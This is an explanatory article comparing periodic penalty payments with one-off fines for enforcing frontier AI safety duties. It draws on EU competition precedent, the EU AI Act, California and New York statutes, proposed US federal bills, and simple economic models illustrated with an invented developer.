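# Periodic penalties and one-off fines for enforcing frontier AI obligations

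## What is a periodic penalty, and how does it differ from a fine?

A periodic penalty payment is a sum that grows for each day (or week) that a firm fails to obey an order, starting from a date set in the regulator's decision. Regulators use it alongside the more familiar one-off fine, a single sum for a breach they have already found. Both matter to frontier AI law because governments have begun to place safety duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and must decide what happens when a developer does not comply.

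Suppose the law requires every frontier developer to publish a safety framework, a document setting out how it tests its models for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. A developer called Larkfield releases a model on 1 March without publishing one. On 1 June the regulator finds the breach and imposes a one-off fine of €30 million, which Larkfield pays. If Larkfield still hasn't published the framework by Christmas, it owes nothing more unless the regulator opens another case and fines it again.

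Suppose instead that the regulator orders Larkfield to publish by 30 June and sets a penalty of €500,000 for every day after that. If Larkfield publishes on 30 June, it owes nothing. If it publishes on 21 July, it owes for twenty days, or €10 million. If it still hasn't published on 29 August, the sixtieth day, the total reaches €30 million, the same amount as the fine, and keeps rising.

### Punishing and compelling

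A fine penalizes a firm for what it has already done. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, describes its competition fines as a sanction on firms that broke the rules, meant to deter them and others from starting or continuing such conduct. The Commission must weigh how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so a one-off fine can reflect duration, but it stops growing once it is set. Competition fines are capped at 10% of the firm's worldwide sales in the preceding financial year.

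A periodic penalty is there to make the firm do something. The EU's standard wording is in Article 24 of Regulation 1/2003, the main law on competition enforcement, which Better Regulation's *Article 24 Periodic penalty payments* reproduces. The Commission may charge up to 5% of a firm's average daily turnover per day "in order to compel" it to end an infringement, keep a binding commitment, hand over information or submit to an inspection. In a 2008 decision against Microsoft the European Commission drew a hard conclusion from that purpose: until a firm actually complies, "mere fruitless efforts" need not count in its favour. (It did give Microsoft some credit for having cut its prices part of the way.)

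The distinction is less clear than this suggests. In the same decision, the Commission said it wanted a sum large enough to deter other firms as well, which is what fines are for. Kramler (2012), a Commission official presenting the court judgment that followed, listed deterrence as a purpose of both fines and periodic penalties. A more reliable test is whether the sum stops growing on the day the firm complies, as a periodic penalty does, or was fixed from the start, as a fine is.

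National legal systems have had relatives of the periodic penalty for a long time:

- A French judge may attach an *astreinte* to any ruling to make sure that the losing party carries it out (French Business Law's *Article L131-1 of the French Code of civil enforcement procedures* has the text). Unlike the Commission in the Microsoft case, the judge who totals up a provisional *astreinte* must consider the difficulties that the party ran into, under French Business Law's *Article L131-4*.
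- A Dutch authority can issue a *last onder dwangsom*, which Law & More's *Order subject to a penalty* explains as an order to end a breach, with a period in which the offender can do so for free and a sum to forfeit afterwards. The authority must also set a maximum total, according to IPLO's *Last onder dwangsom*, a Dutch information page.
- German authorities use *Zwangsgeld*, which they threaten as a fixed amount, not a daily rate. Haufe, a legal publisher, notes that it is not a punishment and requires no fault, and that an authority can repeat and raise it until the person obeys. Bavarian authorities should aim for a sum that matches what the person gains by not complying, even above the usual €50,000 maximum, under Gesetze Bayern's *Art. 31 Zwangsgeld*.
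- US judges have civil contempt. In the US Supreme Court's *International Union, United Mine Workers of America, et al. v. Bagwell* (1994), the justices held that a contempt fine which does not compensate anyone is civil only if the offender can still escape it by obeying, as with a fine per day.

### How the EU procedure runs

In EU law, a periodic penalty takes two decisions, one that threatens a daily rate and a later one that sets the amount the firm owes. An order comes before both decisions, and a court case usually follows them. Microsoft's case went through all of these stages. The Commission had found that Microsoft was withholding technical information that rival server software makers needed to make their products work with Windows.

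1. The regulator adopts a non-compliance decision, a formal finding that the firm has broken the rules, usually with an order to stop. The Commission did this in March 2004. It also fined Microsoft €497 million, a figure given in Crowell & Moring's *Record Fine (EUR 899 million) Imposed on Microsoft Today* (2008), a law firm's note.
2. The order carries a deadline. Microsoft had 120 days to make the information available on reasonable terms.
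3. If the firm misses the deadline, the regulator names a daily rate and the date from which it will run. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 10.11.2005 imposing a periodic penalty payment* (2005) gave Microsoft until 15 December 2005, on pain of €2 million a day. Microsoft's sales in the previous financial year came to $39,788 million, about €85.7 million a day, so the 5% limit stood at €4.28 million. The Commission chose a little under half of it.
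4. The penalty accrues. The potential total rises every day, but the firm does not yet have to pay anything.
5. The regulator adopts a fixing decision, which sets the final amount. In July 2006 the Commission fixed €280.5 million for the period from 16 December 2005 to 20 June 2006. That is 187 days at €1.5 million, the part of the daily rate that it assigned to incomplete technical documents, as the European Commission's *12 juli* (2006), its press release of the day, explains. A second fixing decision in 2008 added €899 million for unreasonable prices over the following sixteen months.
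6. The firm can go to court. Microsoft challenged the second sum, and in June 2012 the EU's General Court upheld the penalty but cut it to €860 million, as SCL's *Microsoft v EU Commission* (2012) reported.

In *Dalmine SpA v Commission of the European Communities* (1998), a case under an older version of the competition rules, the Court of First Instance held that a decision setting a daily rate (step 3) is only a procedural stage. It has no binding legal effect of its own, so a firm cannot ask the court to annul it. Only the fixing decision creates an enforceable debt. The firm therefore cannot delay the process by challenging the daily rate in court, but the regulator cannot collect any money until it has done a second round of work and shown that the firm was out of compliance on the days in question. In Microsoft's case, more than two years passed between the original order and the first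 fixed sum.

The final amount can also be less than the daily rate multiplied by the number of days. Once the firm has complied, Article 24 lets the Commission set a lower figure than the original decision would produce. In its 2008 decision, the Commission imposed €899 million for a period in which the full rates (€2 million a day, then €3 million from August 2006) would have come to roughly €1.42 billion.

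Newer EU laws use the same design. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has the same 5% daily limit and the same purpose of compelling compliance (Prighter, *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*). The Digital Markets Act, which covers the largest digital gatekeepers, has the same discount for firms that have complied (Prighter, *Chapter 5 (Art. 20 - 43)*). Under *Article 75c* of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can impose periodic penalties on the operators covered by that article. The Office is the part of the Commission that enforces the Act against model providers and some AI systems.

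Some EU rules are quicker. Under the aviation safety rules in *Chapter II Non-Compliance Procedure*, the Commission can impose a fine and a daily penalty in one decision if the breach is still going on when it decides. Under the medicines rules in *Chapter II Infringement Procedure*, a daily penalty for a company that does not cooperate with an investigation can run from the day the company receives the decision. Lawmakers therefore do not have to require separate decisions for the breach and the daily rate.

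### Counting forwards and counting backwards

American statutes often set penalties per day too, but these only partly resemble EU periodic penalties. Under a US per-day civil penalty, such as the one in the federal Clean Water Act, a violator is liable for up to a set amount for each day of the violation, counted from its start and usually without any earlier order. An EU periodic penalty accrues only from a date set in a decision, though a fine may cover the days before it.

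Suppose that, in the invented case, Larkfield publishes its framework on 30 June, just in time. Under the EU form it owes no periodic penalty. Under a US-style penalty at the same €500,000 a day, it could owe €60.5 million for the 121 days since 1 March, even though it obeyed the order. Those days include three months before the regulator told it that anything was wrong. In this respect the US per-day penalty is closer to a fine than its name suggests.

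A single European case can use both ways of counting. When the Commission took Greece to court over state aid to Olympic Airways, the European Court of Justice recorded that it asked for two payments: €53,611 for each day of delay after the judgment, and a lump sum of €10,512 multiplied by the number of days the infringement continued. The daily rate for future delay was about five times the rate for past days. In its 2025 text on sanctions against member states, the Commission explains that the lump sum penalises the continuation of the breach, while the daily payment is meant to end it quickly.

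### Three meanings of escalation

People who say that penalties should "escalate" can mean quite different things.

People who call a periodic penalty "escalating" may mean that the total grows. Any periodic penalty escalates in this sense, even at a flat rate. Larkfield owes €500,000 for its hundredth day of delay, the same as for its first, but each day adds to the total.

They may mean a rising daily rate. The Commission did this to Microsoft in July 2006, when it raised the rate from €2 million to €3 million a day for any non-compliance from August onwards. The Commission had to decide on the rise, and it needed another decision before it could collect anything at the new rate.

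Escalation may also mean a higher fine for a repeat offence. For example, the European Commission's 2006 guidelines on competition fines allow it to add up to 100% to the basic amount for each similar earlier infringement. This kind of escalation discourages future breaches. It presses a firm to end a current breach only if the firm expects the regulator to treat further delay as a new offence.

### What frontier AI law asks developers to do

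Whether a daily penalty can have any effect depends on the duty it enforces. The EU AI Act and US state laws such as California's SB 53 differ in scope and detail, but together they impose five main kinds of duty on frontier developers. A developer can keep breaching some of these duties day after day, but it breaches others through a single completed act, after which it is too late to comply.

| Duty | When the breach happens | What a developer can still put right |
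|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Continues until the developer publishes | Nearly everything |
| Assess a model before release | Complete on the day of release | It can assess late, or withdraw the model |
| Secure the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Continues while security is too weak | It can improve security, but cannot take back a stolen copy |
| Report serious incidents | Complete when the deadline passes, though the report may stay missing | It can file late |
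| Answer the regulator's questions | Continues while answers are missing; a false answer is a completed act | It can supply or correct the answers |

The EU AI Act already provides both fines and periodic penalties for the case in the last row. Under Article 75c, the AI Office can fine an operator for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and it can use periodic penalties to make an operator comply with a formal request for information.

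A periodic penalty is an awkward fit for a duty to assess a model before release, because once a developer has released an untested model, no later payment can make the test come first. A regulator can still order the developer to run the assessment now, or to take the model down until it has, and attach a daily penalty to that order. But the penalty would then be enforcing a substitute for the original duty, and the substitute is less useful the longer people have been using the model.

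Even a continuing breach can cause harm that later compliance does not repair. In May 2007 Microsoft offered to apply its lower prices retroactively. The European Commission gave it no credit for the offer, because the old prices had probably already deterred companies that would otherwise have taken a licence.

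## What penalties can frontier AI developers face today?

As of December 2026, EU law allows daily penalties over a frontier developer's chatbot, but the European Commission can impose only one-off fines when a developer breaches its duties as the maker of the underlying model. California and New York cap the penalty for each violation, and New York adds a small daily penalty for failing to make one required filing. Bills in the US Congress would impose penalties of $250,000 or more for each day of a violation, but Congress does not appear to have enacted any of them.

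These are the main penalties in the EU, California and New York:

| Law | Trigger | Amount | Accrual | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 (models) | Breaching the rules for models, or failing to provide information, model access or a measure that the Commission requested | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None, though duration affects the amount | European Commission |
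| EU AI Act, Articles 75c and 99 (systems): fines | Breaching any applicable rule, order or binding commitment | Up to 7% or €35 million for banned practices, 3% or €15 million for most other breaches, 1% or €7.5 million for false information | None | AI Office |
| EU AI Act, Article 75c (systems): periodic penalties | Failing to obey an order, keep a binding commitment or cooperate with an investigation | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | Daily, from a date set in a decision | AI Office |
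| California SB 53 | Failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident, or breaking one's own safety framework | Up to $1 million per violation | None | Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act | Violating the Act's duties | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None, but repeat violations cost more | Attorney General |
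| New York RAISE Act, disclosure statement | Failing to file the statement | $1,000 a day | Daily | New York State |

### Models: fines only

The AI Act treats a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks, separately from an AI system, which is a product built on a model. All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy, with some exceptions for open models. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable models, called models "with systemic risk", must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure.

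The European Commission's *Article 101*, a page of its online guide to the Act, has the current text on penalties for model providers. The Commission can fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently done any of the following:

- broken the Act's rules for models;
- ignored a request for information or documents, or given false or incomplete answers;
- failed to carry out a measure that the Commission requested under Article 93;
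- refused the Commission access to a model that it wanted to evaluate.

Article 101 also mentions periodic penalties once. When the Commission fixes "the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment", it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. The Commission could argue that mentioning periodic penalty payments would be pointless unless it had the power to impose them.

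A court would probably reject that argument, because the rest of Article 101 concerns only fines. Its title refers to fines, it opens with a power to fine, and it lets the EU's Court of Justice review decisions "fixing a fine". It does not set out what a periodic penalty would compel, how high the daily rate could go or when the penalty would start. Article 75c covers these points for AI systems, and its rule on court review expressly mentions periodic penalties.

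The phrase "periodic penalty payments" appears again in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the procedure for fining model providers. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it stops. Investigative steps such as a request for information restart the five-year period, normally up to a maximum of ten years. The provisions on these time limits refer repeatedly to "fines or periodic penalty payments", but the recital that explains them mentions only fines. The Commission adopted the regulation under a power to settle procedure, which it cannot use to create a penalty that the Act lacks. The drafters may have borrowed the wording from laws such as the Digital Services Act, which provide for both kinds of penalty.

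### What the Commission can order a model provider to do

Although it cannot charge a model provider by the day, the Commission can tell it to change its conduct. Article 93 of the AI Act lets it request three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU;
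- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

The first item does not cover the Article 55 duties. The Commission can fine a developer for not properly assessing a model's risks, but it can request that the developer correct this only under one of the other two items. Before making a request, the Commission can also hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding.

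Suppose that Larkfield, the invented developer, refuses to add a safeguard that the Commission has requested under Article 93. The Commission can fine Larkfield up to the same 3% limit. But the Commission first has to send preliminary findings, give Larkfield at least 21 days to reply and, if asked, give it access to the Commission's file. If Larkfield pays the fine and still refuses, the Commission has to start this process again.

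Article 5(3) of the 2026 implementing regulation lets the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures against a model provider before it opens proceedings. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach.

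An interim order against a dangerous model could matter more than any fine. A developer that obeys the order loses sales every day until the Commission lifts it, so it has a reason to fix the problem quickly. But Article 101 does not list disobeying an interim order as a separate ground for a fine, so the Commission would probably have to rely on the underlying breach, or show that the order was also a measure under Article 93. A developer could also argue that a power to write procedural rules does not include banning a model. The Commission's best reply is that Article 93 already allows it to restrict or withdraw models, and that the regulation only sets out when it can do so.

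### Systems: fines and periodic penalties

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the AI Act and introduces Article 75c. The AI Office's new enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's database entry *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

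Under Article 75(1), the AI Office is the only enforcer for two groups of systems. The first is systems, such as a developer's own chatbot, that are built on a general-purpose model by the company that made the model or by another company in the same corporate group. The second is systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine as defined in the Digital Services Act.

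A start-up that builds a product on another company's model falls outside the first group, and a national authority supervises it instead. So does a developer that supplies a model but no system of its own. There are also exceptions for systems that a developer has built on its own model:

- systems related to products under the EU safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, such as medical devices;
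- high-risk systems for critical infrastructure;
- certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions;
- high-risk systems for the administration of justice.

For the systems that remain, the AI Office can use periodic penalties to make a company submit to an investigation or inspection, answer a formal request for information, or give correct and complete answers during an inspection. It can also use them to enforce corrective action, binding commitments and non-compliance decisions.

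Only the last of these requires a formal non-compliance decision. The AI Office can order corrective action and attach a daily penalty to that order under the EU's general law on market surveillance, which governs checks on products already on sale. Article 75c does not require the AI Office to show intent or negligence before it imposes a periodic penalty. That suits a penalty meant to secure compliance, since a company may need pressure to fix a breach it caused innocently.

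The article refers to decisions "fixing" a periodic penalty but, unlike EU competition law, has no express rule allowing a lower final amount for a company that has complied. The AI Office must still keep the penalty proportionate, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. Separately from any penalty, the AI Office can recover the full cost of its supervision and enforcement work on a case of non-compliance.

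### How high is the daily cap?

For each day of delay, a periodic penalty may reach 5% of a company's "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" for the previous financial year. "Average daily" could apply to both income and turnover, or to income alone.

Suppose Larkfield had a turnover of €10 billion last year, or about €27.4 million a day. If "average daily" applies to turnover too, the maximum penalty is 5% of the daily figure, or about €1.37 million for each day of delay. If it doesn't, the maximum is 5% of the annual figure, or €500 million for each day of delay, and Larkfield would owe a full year's turnover after twenty days.

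The lower figure is almost certainly right. EU competition law uses 5% of average daily turnover. The Digital Services Act has the same awkward phrase in its rules for the Commission, but its rules for national regulators clearly state the daily basis. A penalty of €500 million a day would also be hard to reconcile with Article 75c's requirement that penalties be proportionate. On the lower reading, a company charged at the maximum rate would take 219 days to owe 3% of its annual turnover, the limit for most one-off fines under the AI Act.

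### Can a daily penalty reach a duty that rests on the model?

A frontier developer often provides both a model and a system, so the AI Office might try to use Article 75c to enforce the Article 55 duties. The text offers some support for this. The AI Office can act when an operator within Article 75(1) breaks "the relevant provisions of this Regulation", and it can fine infringements of "any applicable provision". Larkfield is such an operator because of its chatbot, and it is subject to Article 55 because of its model.

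But Article 75(1) gives the AI Office this role for obligations "in relation to" the listed AI systems. In their recitals, the European Parliament and Council describe the Commission's power over models as separate, under Article 88, and present the new provisions as a way of supervising systems. The broad reading would also let the AI Office avoid Article 101's requirement of intent or negligence whenever a model provider also ran a chatbot. A court would therefore probably limit Article 75c to duties concerning the system.

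At present, those duties have little to do with catastrophic risk. They include the Act's bans on certain practices, which the 2026 amendments extended to systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. They also include transparency rules, such as the duty to mark AI-generated content. Providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. Most of the rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028. The AI Office could therefore use a daily penalty to make Larkfield mark its chatbot's images, but not to make it assess whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon.

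Article 75c may still help the Commission indirectly. Suppose the AI Office is investigating Larkfield's chatbot and needs test results for the underlying model. It can demand them by formal decision and charge Larkfield for each day it withholds them. Under Article 75a, the AI Office may use what it collects only "for the purpose of this Regulation", which appears to include the Act's rules on models, so the results could support a case under Article 101. But the AI Office would need a genuine reason to want them for its chatbot investigation, and Larkfield could challenge a request that was really about the model.

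### Why are models and systems treated differently?

The legislators do not seem to have said why the AI Office should have periodic penalties for certain AI systems but not for the models they are built on. The recitals to the 2026 amendments explain why the Office should supervise those systems (the EU wanted coherent enforcement by the body that already oversees the models), but not why the penalties differ.

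The difference seems to have been a by-product of how the law was negotiated. The Commission's original proposal left the AI Office's penalties for systems to a later implementing act. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, moved them into the AI Act itself and added periodic penalties. The European Parliament and Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a table comparing the negotiating positions in May, shows an article on periodic penalties from the Council but no equivalent from the Commission or Parliament.

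Governments did discuss the new powers. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) records several objections and suggestions:

- Germany asked whether all the new provisions were necessary, and whether leaving them out of the Act would allow more flexibility.
- The Netherlands replied, in effect, that penalties are an essential part of a law and belong in its main text. It proposed extending Article 101 to cover systems, but with fines only.
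- Austria wanted the text to make clear that periodic penalties were not the only kind available. It also asked for them to cover corrective action, as the final version does.
- Spain asked why the AI Office's periodic penalties should have a 5% cap when the Act set no such limit for other operators.

None of these comments addresses why model providers should be exempt. They are most likely exempt because the negotiators were writing powers for the systems that the AI Office was taking over from national authorities, and did not change the separate rules for models. If so, the exemption reflects the scope of the negotiations more than any judgment that fines work better for models.

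### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets penalties for large frontier developers. These are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The penalty depends on how severe the violation was, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

SB 53 sets no daily penalty. A developer that fails to publish its safety framework faces a maximum penalty of $1 million for that violation, whether it publishes a week late or a year late, although the Attorney General could treat a long delay as more severe. Failing to report an incident or breaking a promise in the framework is a further violation, for which the developer can owe more.

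The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer has yet faced a penalty under it.

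The main argument for the amendments was consistency with California. Hochul said the law built on California's framework and created a common benchmark for leading technology states. Consistency is a better argument for similar duties than for similar penalties. Similar duties let a developer write one framework and one set of incident procedures, while a higher maximum penalty in New York would not require a developer to do anything different, and a developer that complied would never pay it. Proportionality is a stronger argument for the cut, because many of the duties concern documents and reports, and $30 million could be excessive for a minor or late filing. But $30 million was a maximum, so a court could have imposed far less for a small mistake.

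Under the final RAISE Act, the maximum penalty triples for a repeat violation, and the penalty for a missing disclosure statement grows by $1,000 a day. The daily penalty would take a thousand days to reach $1 million, so for a large company it is more a reminder than a serious financial threat.

Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315.

### Bills in Congress

Three federal proposals would rely much more heavily on daily penalties:

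- The FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million per violation per day, and $10 million in cases involving emergency orders.
- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a federal testing programme before deployment. A developer that broke this rule would owe at least $1 million a day.
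- A bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would set the figure at $250,000 per violation per day.

For a single violation lasting sixty days, the FRONTIER Act's ordinary maximum penalty would be $60 million. The Schatz–Warner figure would give a penalty of $15 million, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would set a minimum of $60 million. California's maximum would still be $1 million.

Whether a penalty is set as a minimum or a maximum matters as much as the stated amount. With a maximum, an enforcer can charge less for a minor breach or a smaller company, but a developer may expect to negotiate the sum down. A minimum makes the cost of delay more predictable, but the enforcer can't charge less when a company misunderstood the rule and corrected itself within a few days.

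A penalty charged "per violation per day" is also uncertain because violations can be counted in different ways. If Larkfield releases one untested model in three versions, an enforcer might count one violation or three, and the daily charge under the Schatz–Warner figure would be either $250,000 or $750,000. A clear definition of a violation would let a developer work out what another day of delay will cost.

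## When does a daily penalty make a firm fix a breach sooner?

A daily penalty speeds up a fix when another day of delay costs the firm more than it earns. Suppose a firm gains *b* for each day that it leaves a breach in place, owes a penalty of *r* for each of those days, and puts the chance that it will really have to pay at *q*. Delay stops paying when:

*q* × *r* > *b*

The gain *b* might be sales that the firm would lose by making the fix, or a lead over a competitor. It does not include the whole cost of the fix. If a firm must eventually spend €50 million on a fix, waiting a day saves it only a day's interest, or about €14,000 at 10% a year.

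This view of offenders goes back to Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money another way. A lawmaker can then deter offences by raising either the chance of punishment or its severity.

Before a breach, a firm facing a one-off fine *F* weighs the expected fine against everything it would earn from the breach. But if *F* doesn't depend on how long the breach lasts, then once the firm has paid it, or is sure it will have to, another day in breach adds nothing to the fine and still earns the firm *b*.

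A fixed fine can push a firm to fix a breach sooner if the regulator has not yet discovered it. If a quiet fix would remove the risk of discovery, each day of delay adds a small chance of paying the whole fine. With a 1% chance of discovery each day, a €300 million fine costs the firm an expected €3 million per day of delay. This pressure ends once the regulator has its evidence.

### An example with numbers

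The figures here are invented. Larkfield sells access to a model that lacks a safeguard the law requires. It could add the safeguard overnight, but would then lose €2 million a day in sales. It will certainly have to pay any penalty that applies.

| Penalty | Cost of another day's delay | Larkfield's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| €300 million fine after two years, whatever the duration | Nothing | Never add the safeguard |
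| €1 million a day after the order's deadline | €1 million | Never add it, and keep €1 million a day |
| €3 million a day after the order's deadline | €3 million | Add it by the deadline |

Over two years the breach earns Larkfield €1.46 billion. The fine is about a fifth of that, or what the breach earns in 150 days. If Larkfield had expected the breach to be useful for less than 150 days, the fine would have deterred it from breaching the law.

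The €1 million rate would raise €730 million over two years, more than twice as much as the fine, without bringing the safeguard forward by a day. (The AI Act would allow this rate for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, but not the €3 million rate.)

Discounting weakens the fine further. If Larkfield values money at 10% a year, a €300 million fine due in two years costs it €248 million in today's money. The fine then offsets 126 days of delay instead of 150. The discounted fine deters fewer breaches and still has no effect on when Larkfield ends one.

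Periodic penalties lose value in the same way, because the firm earns *b* today and pays *r* only after a decision sets the amount, and perhaps after a court case. If Larkfield pays two years late and without interest, the €3 million rate is worth €2.48 million, which is still enough to make delay unprofitable. If it also expects a one-in-five chance of never paying, the rate is worth €1.98 million, and delay is profitable again. Lags of this length happen in practice. In 2012, the General Court settled the amount of Microsoft's second penalty, which covered days in 2006 and 2007.

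Charging interest would keep a penalty from losing real value over time. Joseph Harrington (2014), in *Penalties and the deterrence of unlawful collusion*, cites an estimate that the lack of interest halved the real value of US antitrust penalties in the mid-1970s, when the average cartel lasted 8.6 years.

A daily rate just above *b* is enough to make a firm start on a fix, but most fixes take time, and a much higher rate gives the firm reason to finish sooner. Suppose the safeguard takes sixty days to build and the order allows thirty. Finishing a day sooner saves Larkfield €3 million in penalties and costs it €2 million in sales, so it will spend up to €1 million on extra engineers to save that day. At €10 million a day, it would spend up to €8 million.

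### The case for fines

The comparison so far has assumed a fixed fine, but many fines grow with the length of the breach. Under the European Commission's 2006 guidelines on competition fines, the starting amount is up to 30% of the firm's affected sales, multiplied by the number of years the infringement lasted. The Commission then adds an "entry fee" of 15–25% of those sales, however short the infringement was (Competition Policy International, 2021). The previous guidelines, from 1998, increased the fine by at most 10% for each year.

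If an infringement affects sales of €1 billion a year and the Commission uses a 15% share, each year of infringement adds €150 million to the starting amount of the fine, or about €411,000 a day. The count begins on the first day of the infringement, and no order is needed. A firm that expects each day to add €3 million to its fine has as much reason to stop as it would under a periodic penalty of €3 million a day, provided it is equally likely to have to pay and would pay equally soon.

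Harrington calculated how large fines must be to deter cartels, assuming that the authorities have a 5–20% chance of catching a cartel in any year. A fine that doesn't depend on how long the cartel lasted may have to be 5 to 20 times the extra profit a firm makes from a year of collusion. If the fine grows with each year of collusion, adding 0.125 to 2.5 times that profit per year would be enough.

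The gap is so large because cartel members depend on each other. They can foresee that their growing liability will eventually make it worthwhile for one of them to defect, so they have little reason to trust each other at the start. A developer that skips a safety duty on its own has no partners who might defect. Harrington's low figures therefore don't apply to Larkfield, though a growing fine would still give Larkfield a reason to stop.

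Motchenkova and Kort (2006), in *Analysis of Current Penalty Schemes for Violations of Antitrust Laws*, modelled a single firm that chooses how far to raise its prices illegally. In their model, a fixed fine stops the offence completely only if it is large enough to bankrupt the firm, but a fine proportional to the firm's accumulated illegal gains stops it in the long run, even if the fine is moderate. Once penalties are high, raising the chance of punishment reduces the offence more than raising the penalty further.

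An accumulating fine can stop the offence in their model because each further day exposes the firm to the whole fine accumulated so far. Suppose Larkfield's fine grows by €3 million a day and the regulator has a 0.1% chance of catching it each day. On day 10, the expected fine from continuing for another day is 0.1% of €30 million, or €30,000. By day 667, it is 0.1% of €2 billion, which equals the €2 million Larkfield gains from another day, so it stops. If the chance of discovery were twice as high, Larkfield would stop at about day 333.

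But Motchenkova and Kort assume that the authorities can catch a firm only while it is offending. Under the AI Act, the Commission has five years to fine a model provider after a continuing breach ends, so a developer that stops may still have to pay for the earlier days and saves only the penalty that the next day would have added. Motchenkova is also more pessimistic about existing law in *Determination of Optimal Penalties for Antitrust Violations in a Dynamic Setting*, where firms in the model do not fully comply under the penalty schemes that the EU and US use.

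A better argument for fines is that they can cover the time before the order. If the deadline in the regulator's order falls a year after the breach begins, Larkfield earns €730 million from the breach, adds the safeguard on the last permitted day and owes no periodic penalty. It also gains €2 million for every day it prolongs the investigation. A fine of €3 million a day, certain to be imposed and counted from the start of the breach, would have stopped it from releasing the model without the safeguard, as would a fixed fine larger than everything it expected to earn.

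Preventing a breach that could cause irreversible harm is worth much more than ending it quickly. A periodic penalty does little to prevent such a breach if the developer knows it can comply later without paying a penalty.

Even so, fines have some weaknesses once the regulator has found a breach:

- A fine has to make up for the breaches that the regulator never finds. If Larkfield has a one-in-four chance of being caught and fined, each day must add more than €8 million to the fine to outweigh a €2 million gain. After an order, the regulator already knows about the breach, and a periodic penalty just over €2 million is enough if Larkfield is sure to pay.
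- A fine that grows by €3 million a day reaches a legal maximum of €300 million on day 100. From then on it works like a fixed fine.
- The firm may not know what another day will add. Article 101 of the AI Act makes duration relevant to a fine for model providers, but sets no daily figure.

If a regulator combines a periodic penalty with a fine calculated from the first day of the breach, the firm is penalised for the days before the order and still has a daily incentive to fix the breach after it.

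### Flat and rising rates

If the daily penalty and the firm's daily gain from the breach both stay constant, the firm should fix the breach by the deadline or never. If the gain exceeds the penalty on the first day, it does so on every later day too.

A rising rate can produce a fix somewhere in between. Suppose the penalty is €1 million a day for the first thirty days, €2 million for the next thirty and €3 million after that. Larkfield profits from delay during the first thirty days, breaks even during the next thirty and adds the safeguard before the rate reaches €3 million. At a flat rate of €3 million a day, it would have added the safeguard by the deadline.

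One reason to start low is that the regulator may not know *b*, and a rate that keeps rising will eventually exceed it. A low starting rate also reduces the penalty for a firm that is trying to comply and needs a few more weeks. If the safeguard takes sixty days to build, Larkfield has to begin at once to finish before the rate reaches €3 million. Announcing the increases in advance therefore gets the work started earlier than the first month's rate alone would.

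A flat rate can also become too low. If sales of the unsafe model double, Larkfield gains €4 million a day and the €3 million penalty no longer outweighs that. The regulator could write automatic increases into its first decision. Otherwise, it would have to adopt a new decision to raise the rate, as the Commission did with Microsoft.

### A cap on the total

A maximum total can turn a periodic penalty into a fixed fine. Suppose Larkfield owes €3 million a day up to a maximum of €150 million, reached after fifty days. If it expects to sell the model for another year, it can earn €730 million by ignoring the order. That is more than the maximum penalty, so the penalty gives it no financial reason to comply.

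If Larkfield plans to replace the model in seventy days, it would gain only €140 million from ignoring the order, and should comply at once. But suppose it misjudges the penalty and waits twenty days. It then owes €60 million whether or not it complies. At most €90 million more can accrue, while the remaining fifty days of sales are worth €100 million. Holding out is now the better choice, even though complying was better at first.

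Beres (1994), in *Civil Contempt and the Rational Contemnor*, found the same effect in a model of witnesses jailed by US judges for refusing to testify. A federal witness can spend at most eighteen months in jail. A witness who loses 4 units of welfare each month would lose 72 over the whole term, so one who would lose 60 by testifying should do so immediately. Each month served leaves less jail time to avoid, so the pressure to testify falls. This happens even if jail gets harder to bear. If the witness loses 2 units a month for the first six months and 5 a month after that, the remaining loss falls from 72 to 60 over those first six months.

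Beres concluded that a rational witness testifies at once or never, unless something changes. The witness may find jail worse, or harder to endure, than expected. Testifying may become safer, perhaps because the government offers protection. Or the witness may lose hope of an early release.

Unlike the witness, a firm earns money while it waits, so a rising daily penalty can lead it to fix a breach late even if it learns nothing new. But under a flat rate, a firm that pays for months and then complies has probably either learned something new or needed the time to build the fix.

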